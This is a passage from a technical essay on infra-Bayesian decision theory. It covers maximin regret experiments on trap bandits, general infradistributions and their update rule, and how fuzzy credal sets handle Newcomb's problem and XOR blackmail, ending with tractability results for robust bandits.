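| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret in this table is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world, a stricter benchmark than the maximin value. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the median infra-Bayesian run in a mostly risky setting included just one. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100. The same run has almost no regret against the maximin benchmark. The agent's credal set included risky worlds, so it could guarantee at most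 about 0.3 per pull, which is roughly what it earned.

The large difference in the mostly risky setting depends on the prior that Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agent. Once an agent knows which arm pays better, pulling that arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids it whenever it assigns a probability above 4% to a risky world. Their prior of 0.01 is below this threshold, but a prior of 0.5 would have made the Bayesian agent about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one.

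Another experiment in the paper has the same limitation. One arm's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both chances may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm. Each Bayesian agent is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose worse. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. The experiments show that maximin can protect an agent from a bad prior, but not that it does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

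### Is maximin too pessimistic?

The 99 pulls of the worse arm illustrate a common complaint, that maximin means planning around worst cases nobody should plan around, such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. *Knightian uncertainty*, an older essay against the rule, adds that maximin isn't consistently cautious. Its character Perry has to choose a drawer without knowing which of two boxes it is in. Perry plans for the worse box and picks the drawer with the higher expected utility there, even though that drawer loses $1,000 99% of the time. The essay concludes that Perry is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and just as reckless as a Bayesian about the other.

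Infra-Bayesians reply that they want guarantees, which only worst-case reasoning provides. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation, though it may be less than the highest expectation in the set. This defends treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but someone who prefers a higher average to a higher guarantee has no reason to accept it.

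Another reply is that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and one of its many hypotheses may put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. Likewise, suppose that in the sequence where every other bit is 0, the seemingly patternless bits are 1 with probability 0.6. If the agent has both the broad hypothesis and a narrower one that includes this probability, it can bet on 1 occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. It loses little this way if the narrow hypothesis is false, and wins steadily if it is true.

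How well this works depends on how much time the agent has. If the agent in the trap experiment had treated "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis, it could have tested it by pulling the better-paying arm 500 times. In a risky world, that many pulls would pass without a catastrophe less than 1% of the time. The test would lose up to 4,800 in expected reward. That is worthwhile over a million pulls, because avoiding the arm in a safe world would give up 400,000, but not over 100 pulls, when avoiding it would give up only 40. The reply also assumes that hypotheses simple enough to learn are informative enough to be useful, which some readers of the theory doubt.

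Some milder rules make the same choices as maximin with a different set. Suppose an agent values an option at 0.8 times its worst case plus 0.2 times its best case. Bet C on the unknown urn, where the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. Maximin gives the same value if we mix a 0.6 probability of red into every member of the set with weight 0.2, which changes the interval to [0.44, 0.6]. In general, mixing in the distribution that is best for the agent's preferred option keeps that option optimal under maximin. However, we need to know the preferred option to construct the new set, so this shows that maximin can reproduce the milder rule's choices without showing how to find them.

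### Probabilities over worst-case hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent with many hypotheses usually weighs them with a prior, an ordinary probability distribution over crisp causal laws. It chooses a policy that maximises the average, under the prior, of its worst-case value for each hypothesis. Its average regret under the prior measures how well it learns. One advantage of using a prior is that hopeless hypotheses don't affect the choice of policy. For example, a hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does adds the same amount to the value of every policy. If the meteor were instead one possibility within a single credal set, it could be the worst case for every policy, so they would all have the same value.

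A commenter on one of Gelb's posts found it strange that the agent treats the choice between laws as random but the choice within a law as adversarial. The commenter also asked how anyone could justify probabilities over laws if the truth is too complicated to be one of the hypotheses.

Kosoy replied that the truth may be outside the class while some law in the class still describes part of it correctly. One could start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones, then replace each description with a manageable law that leaves out some detail, which gives a probability distribution over laws. Kosoy added that the prior is optional, because the bounds in Kosoy's papers hold for each hypothesis separately. One could also use a credal set of priors over laws, which includes both approaches as special cases.

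A bound on average regret under a prior still bounds the regret on each law, though more loosely for less probable laws. Regret on a law is never negative, so if the average regret is 5 and a law has probability 0.01, regret on that law is at most 5/0.01 = 500.

The reply explains where the weights could come from, but bad weights can still do harm. If the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment had treated "safe" and "risky" as two laws and given the risky one a probability of 0.01, it would have been the same as the Bayesian agent with the bad prior, which had a catastrophe rate of 0.650. It avoided that result only because its designers put both kinds of world into one credal set, which is also why it never took advantage of the safe worlds.

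## Betting, updating and Newcomb's problem: what crisp infradistributions leave out

A credal set either includes a distribution or excludes it, and every member counts equally when the agent looks for the worst case. General infradistributions allow intermediate cases. They are built from a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is a fixed amount of utility. It gives a payoff function f the value λ·E_μ[f] + b.

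An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures, and h(f) is now the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives to f. The set must also be normalised, so that a payoff of 0 in every outcome is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every outcome is worth 1. The lowest b in the set is therefore 0, and the lowest λ + b is 1.

Raising b only increases the expected values an a-measure gives, so only the points whose b cannot be lowered without leaving the set matter. Kosoy and Appel name several kinds of infradistribution according to the conditions these points meet. Each example in the table has two outcomes, x and y.

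| Kind | Points that matter | Property of h | Example: h(f) is the lower of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) | f(x) and 3f(y) |
| Cohomogenous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | f(x) and 0.5 + 0.5f(y) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | f(x) and 0.2 + f(y) |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | f(x) and f(y) |

Any two of the first three conditions imply crispness. For example, if b = 0 and λ + b = 1, then λ = 1. The cohomogenous example is the rule described earlier, under which an agent could not plan without looking up its past earnings.

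### Staking part of your money

A reader of the early posts asked Kosoy about an agent that only suspects some unpredictable bits are more likely to be 1 than 0. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1. But a crisp agent whose utility is linear in money never strictly prefers a small bet to both betting nothing and betting the maximum.

Suppose the agent has $0.50 and can stake any part of it, s, at even odds on outcome 1. Let g be +1 if the bet wins and −1 if it loses. Then

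h(0.5 + s·g) = 0.5 + s·h(g),

which is a straight line in s. The best stake is everything if h(g) is positive and nothing if h(g) is negative. An agent that puts the probability of 1 between 0.6 and 0.8 has h(g) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and stakes all $0.50. With the interval [0.4, 0.6], h(g) is −0.2 and the agent keeps its money. A Bayesian with linear utility behaves in the same way, because a single distribution is a crisp set with one member.

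Kosoy answered with a belief that isn't crisp, generated by the a-measures 3δ₀ and δ₁, where δ₀ puts all the probability on outcome 0 and δ₁ on outcome 1. A stake of s leaves the agent with 0.5 − s after a 0 and 0.5 + s after a 1, so the stake's value is the lower of 3(0.5 − s) and 0.5 + s. The best stake is s = 0.25, where both equal 0.75. Staking nothing is worth 0.5, and staking everything is worth 0.

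The reader was not satisfied, because a credal set is a claim about reality, that the true distribution is inside it, while the 3 looked like a number picked to rationalise the agent's behaviour. Appel's reply in the same discussion partly supports this worry. Infradistributions can represent a very wide range of risk-averse rules, so an agent's choices don't show whether it is uncertain about the world or merely dislikes risk.

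Kosoy suggested interpreting the belief by the guarantee it gives. A crisp set guarantees the same minimum expected utility for every distribution in it and nothing for the others. With a non-crisp infradistribution, the guaranteed minimum depends on the true distribution. In the example, if the true probability of outcome 1 is p, the matching a-measure has scale 3/(1 + 2p). The agent's true expected wealth is therefore at least 0.75 × (1 + 2p)/3 = (1 + 2p)/4, which rises from $0.25 when p is 0 to $0.75 when p is 1. On this reading, a general infradistribution is a fuzzy property of the true distribution, while a crisp one is a property that the distribution either has or lacks.

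That gives the scales a meaning, but the agent still needs a reason to use a scale of 3. A scale of 2 would lower the best stake to about $0.17.

### Changing your mind after the news

Updating gives a stronger reason to go beyond crisp infradistributions, because here the scales come from the agent's own earlier beliefs. Suppose an urn comes from one of two factories. One factory's urns hold 60 red balls, 10 black and 30 yellow, and the other's hold 10 red, 30 black and 60 yellow. The agent's credal set is the convex hull of these two distributions. Someone will draw a ball and announce whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets nothing. If it isn't, the agent can choose either a bet that pays $1 if the ball is black or a guaranteed $0.20.

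Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has a worst-case value of $0.10, which occurs if the urn has 10 black balls. A plan to take the $0.20 has a worst-case value of $0.20 × 0.4 = $0.08, which occurs if the urn has 60 yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to condition each distribution in the set separately. The probability of black becomes 1/7 for the urn with few black balls and 3/4 for the other. The bet on black now has a worst-case value of about $0.14, so the agent prefers the certain $0.20. It has abandoned its plan even though the plan already allowed for this news, and beforehand it would have paid up to two cents to prevent the change.

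The reversal happens because conditioning each distribution separately discards the probability it gave to the observation that the ball is not yellow. Before that observation, the certain $0.20 looked poor because the ball might well be yellow. Conditioning removes that possibility from both distributions and discards the fact that yellow was twice as likely under one as under the other.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information. Let f be the payoff if the announced event happens, let g be what the agent would have received otherwise, and write [f, g] for the two together. The value of f after the news is

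(h[f, g] − h[0, g]) / (h[1, g] − h[0, g]).

When updating, the agent subtracts the same number from the value of every plan and divides the result by the same positive number, so it ranks the plans the same way before and after the observation. This property is called dynamic consistency. When the credal set has only one member, g cancels out and the formula gives ordinary Bayesian conditioning.

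For the urn, g is 0. Removing yellow leaves the two distributions with total probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. Dividing both by the smaller total, 0.4, gives scales of 1.75 and 1.

| Choice | Before the news | Conditioning each member | Infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if black | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Certain $0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agent still bets on black, but its belief is no longer crisp. It is homogenous, because both offsets are still 0.

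Offsets appear when the excluded outcome would have paid something. Suppose a yellow ball would have paid $1. Before the update, the plan to bet on black is worth $0.40 and the plan to take the $0.20 is worth $0.44, so the agent should take the $0.20. After the update, the urn with few yellow balls has scale 1 and offset 0, and the other has scale 0.57 and offset 0.43. The belief is now cohomogenous, and betting on black is worth 0.14 while taking the $0.20 is worth 0.20. The agent's best choice after hearing "not yellow" therefore depends on what a yellow ball would have paid.

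Appel finds the cohomogenous version more sensible for an agent that doesn't care about the excluded cases. The worst-case value tends to come from distributions that made the news unlikely if those cases count as the worst possible result, and from distributions that made it likely if they count as the best.

When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, the update also multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the divisor, which measures how much is still at stake under that hypothesis. A hypothesis gets weight zero if nothing the agent does matters any more under it. The calculation is manageable when the set has finitely many corners. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners in their simulated agent, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so never creates new corners.

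It is less clear how much the theory needs this rule. A commenter on *[Closed] Job Offering*, Abram's March 2022 advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to more people, wrote that the theory had to generalise sets of distributions to get a good update rule, and that its guarantees depended on this. Kosoy doubted that the rule was necessary and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. Kosoy also noted that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993.

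An agent can stay consistent with a crisp set by choosing a complete plan at the start and following it. The bandit algorithm IUCB, for example, never conditions its credal sets. The conflict never arises in the tiger example, because Nature makes a new choice each year from a set that depends only on the current state.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A perfect predictor called Omega has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

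If Nature could fill the opaque box or leave it empty regardless of the agent's choice, one-boxing would guarantee nothing and two-boxing would guarantee $1,000, so a maximin agent would take both boxes. That model leaves out that Omega is always right. Infra-Bayesians account for this by letting probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an agent two-boxing after Omega correctly predicted that it would one-box.

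Losses here run from 0 to 1, and missing probability adds no loss. A contradiction therefore gives the agent the lowest possible loss, so Nature gains nothing by causing one. If we use rewards instead of losses, missing probability counts as utility 1, so a distribution with total probability λ is an a-measure with b = 1 − λ. These a-measures are the cohomogenous ones in the table.

The resulting sets are fuzzy sets of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership in such a set is the largest number p, up to 1, for which p times the distribution is in the set. By convention, the set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members, which never changes the largest expected loss.

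In Newcomb's problem, Nature first chooses Omega's prediction. If the agent's action matches the prediction, the agent receives the corresponding money, with a loss of 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000. If the action doesn't match, all the probability vanishes, so the expected loss is 0. One-boxing therefore has an expected loss of 0 whichever prediction Nature chooses. Two-boxing has an expected loss of 1 if Nature chooses the matching prediction, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case expected loss one-boxes.

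The plain version of the problem does not need this machinery. The hypothesis it produces is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields $1 million and two-boxing yields $1,000, and a crisp causal law can express that environment. The simulated Newcomb test by Aryal and colleagues does not need the machinery either. Their agent knows the payoffs ($10 and $1) and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and it one-boxes when the accuracy exceeds 0.55, the same threshold that a direct calculation of expected reward gives.

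### XOR blackmail

The missing probability matters more in another problem, XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay.

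An agent that pays when it gets the letter will therefore get it whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time. An agent that refuses gets it only when there are termites. Paying has no effect on the termites. Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends paying, because it treats an action as evidence about the world, and paying is good evidence that the house is sound. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it refuses. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows evidential decision theory gets the million, while one that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes.

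Let the loss be 1 for the termite damage, 0.001 for paying and 0 for neither. Nature again chooses the prediction.

| Agent's policy | Loss if Nature predicts paying | Loss if Nature predicts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If Nature predicts refusal but the agent pays, the letter arrives only in the 1% of cases with termites. Those cases vanish because the agent contradicts the prediction, leaving the 99% with no loss. If Nature predicts payment but the agent refuses, the 99% of cases with a letter vanish, leaving the 1% with termites and no letter. The agent refuses, which saves it an average of $990 compared with paying.

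No single ordinary environment gives both policies the right results, because the letter comes before the agent acts and its probability would have to depend on what the agent does later. A crisp set can still give the same worst-case losses as the fuzzy one if we add an imaginary outcome with zero loss and move the missing probability there. Early infra-Bayesian posts call this outcome Nirvana. But the agent's hypothesis then includes an outcome that nobody will ever observe.

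Fuzzy sets don't solve every problem with a predictor. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Nature can predict two-boxing and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. In the worst case it gets at most $1,000, whatever it planned to do with a full box, even though an agent committed to one-boxing would really get the million.

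The difficulty disappears over many rounds if Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake. If the error rate is 1% and Nature repeats a false prediction of two-boxing for 500 rounds, the chance that no round contradicts the prediction is less than 1%. One-boxing when the box is full then becomes the best policy.

### Which kind an agent needs

Early in the project, Appel called crispness the most important and best-behaved condition in the table, because convex sets of distributions had already been studied and because crispness makes it easier to plan with discounted rewards.

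Kosoy was more reserved in comments under Abram's 2022 advertisement, writing that it wasn't clear which kind of infradistribution the theory needs, anywhere between crisp and fully general. Cohomogenous ones seemed to work better than crisp ones for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a 2021 theory of how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it. The early results on learning instead suggested using affine infradistributions, a narrower class than crisp ones. These are credal sets defined by equations, like those in the traffic example. Kosoy saw advantages in both for a logic of infradistributions and thought a synthesis might be possible, but did not know of one.

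The learning papers that followed all describe hypotheses by credal sets. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm works with affine credal sets, while the 2025 paper with Appel covers credal sets more generally. This shows which objects Kosoy finds useful for learning theory, but the papers don't address physicalism, so they don't settle that question.

In 2022, Kosoy also suggested that affine sets might allow efficient algorithms. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proves this for one special case. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis requires the expected outcome to satisfy linear equations that depend on the arm. These equations confine the possible combinations of arm and expected outcome to a flat subspace. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that approximates the part of this subspace it has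 seen, and enlarges it when the average outcome falls too far outside. It doesn't need to learn about directions that Nature doesn't use. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes range over a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions on a finite list) instead of a ball, or letting the arms range over a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Planning was easy for the tiger group because it had only two actions to compare in each state, whereas here the agent must search a continuous range of arms. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of hypotheses for which planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard. Efficient algorithms therefore require assumptions beyond the hypotheses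 being crisp or affine.
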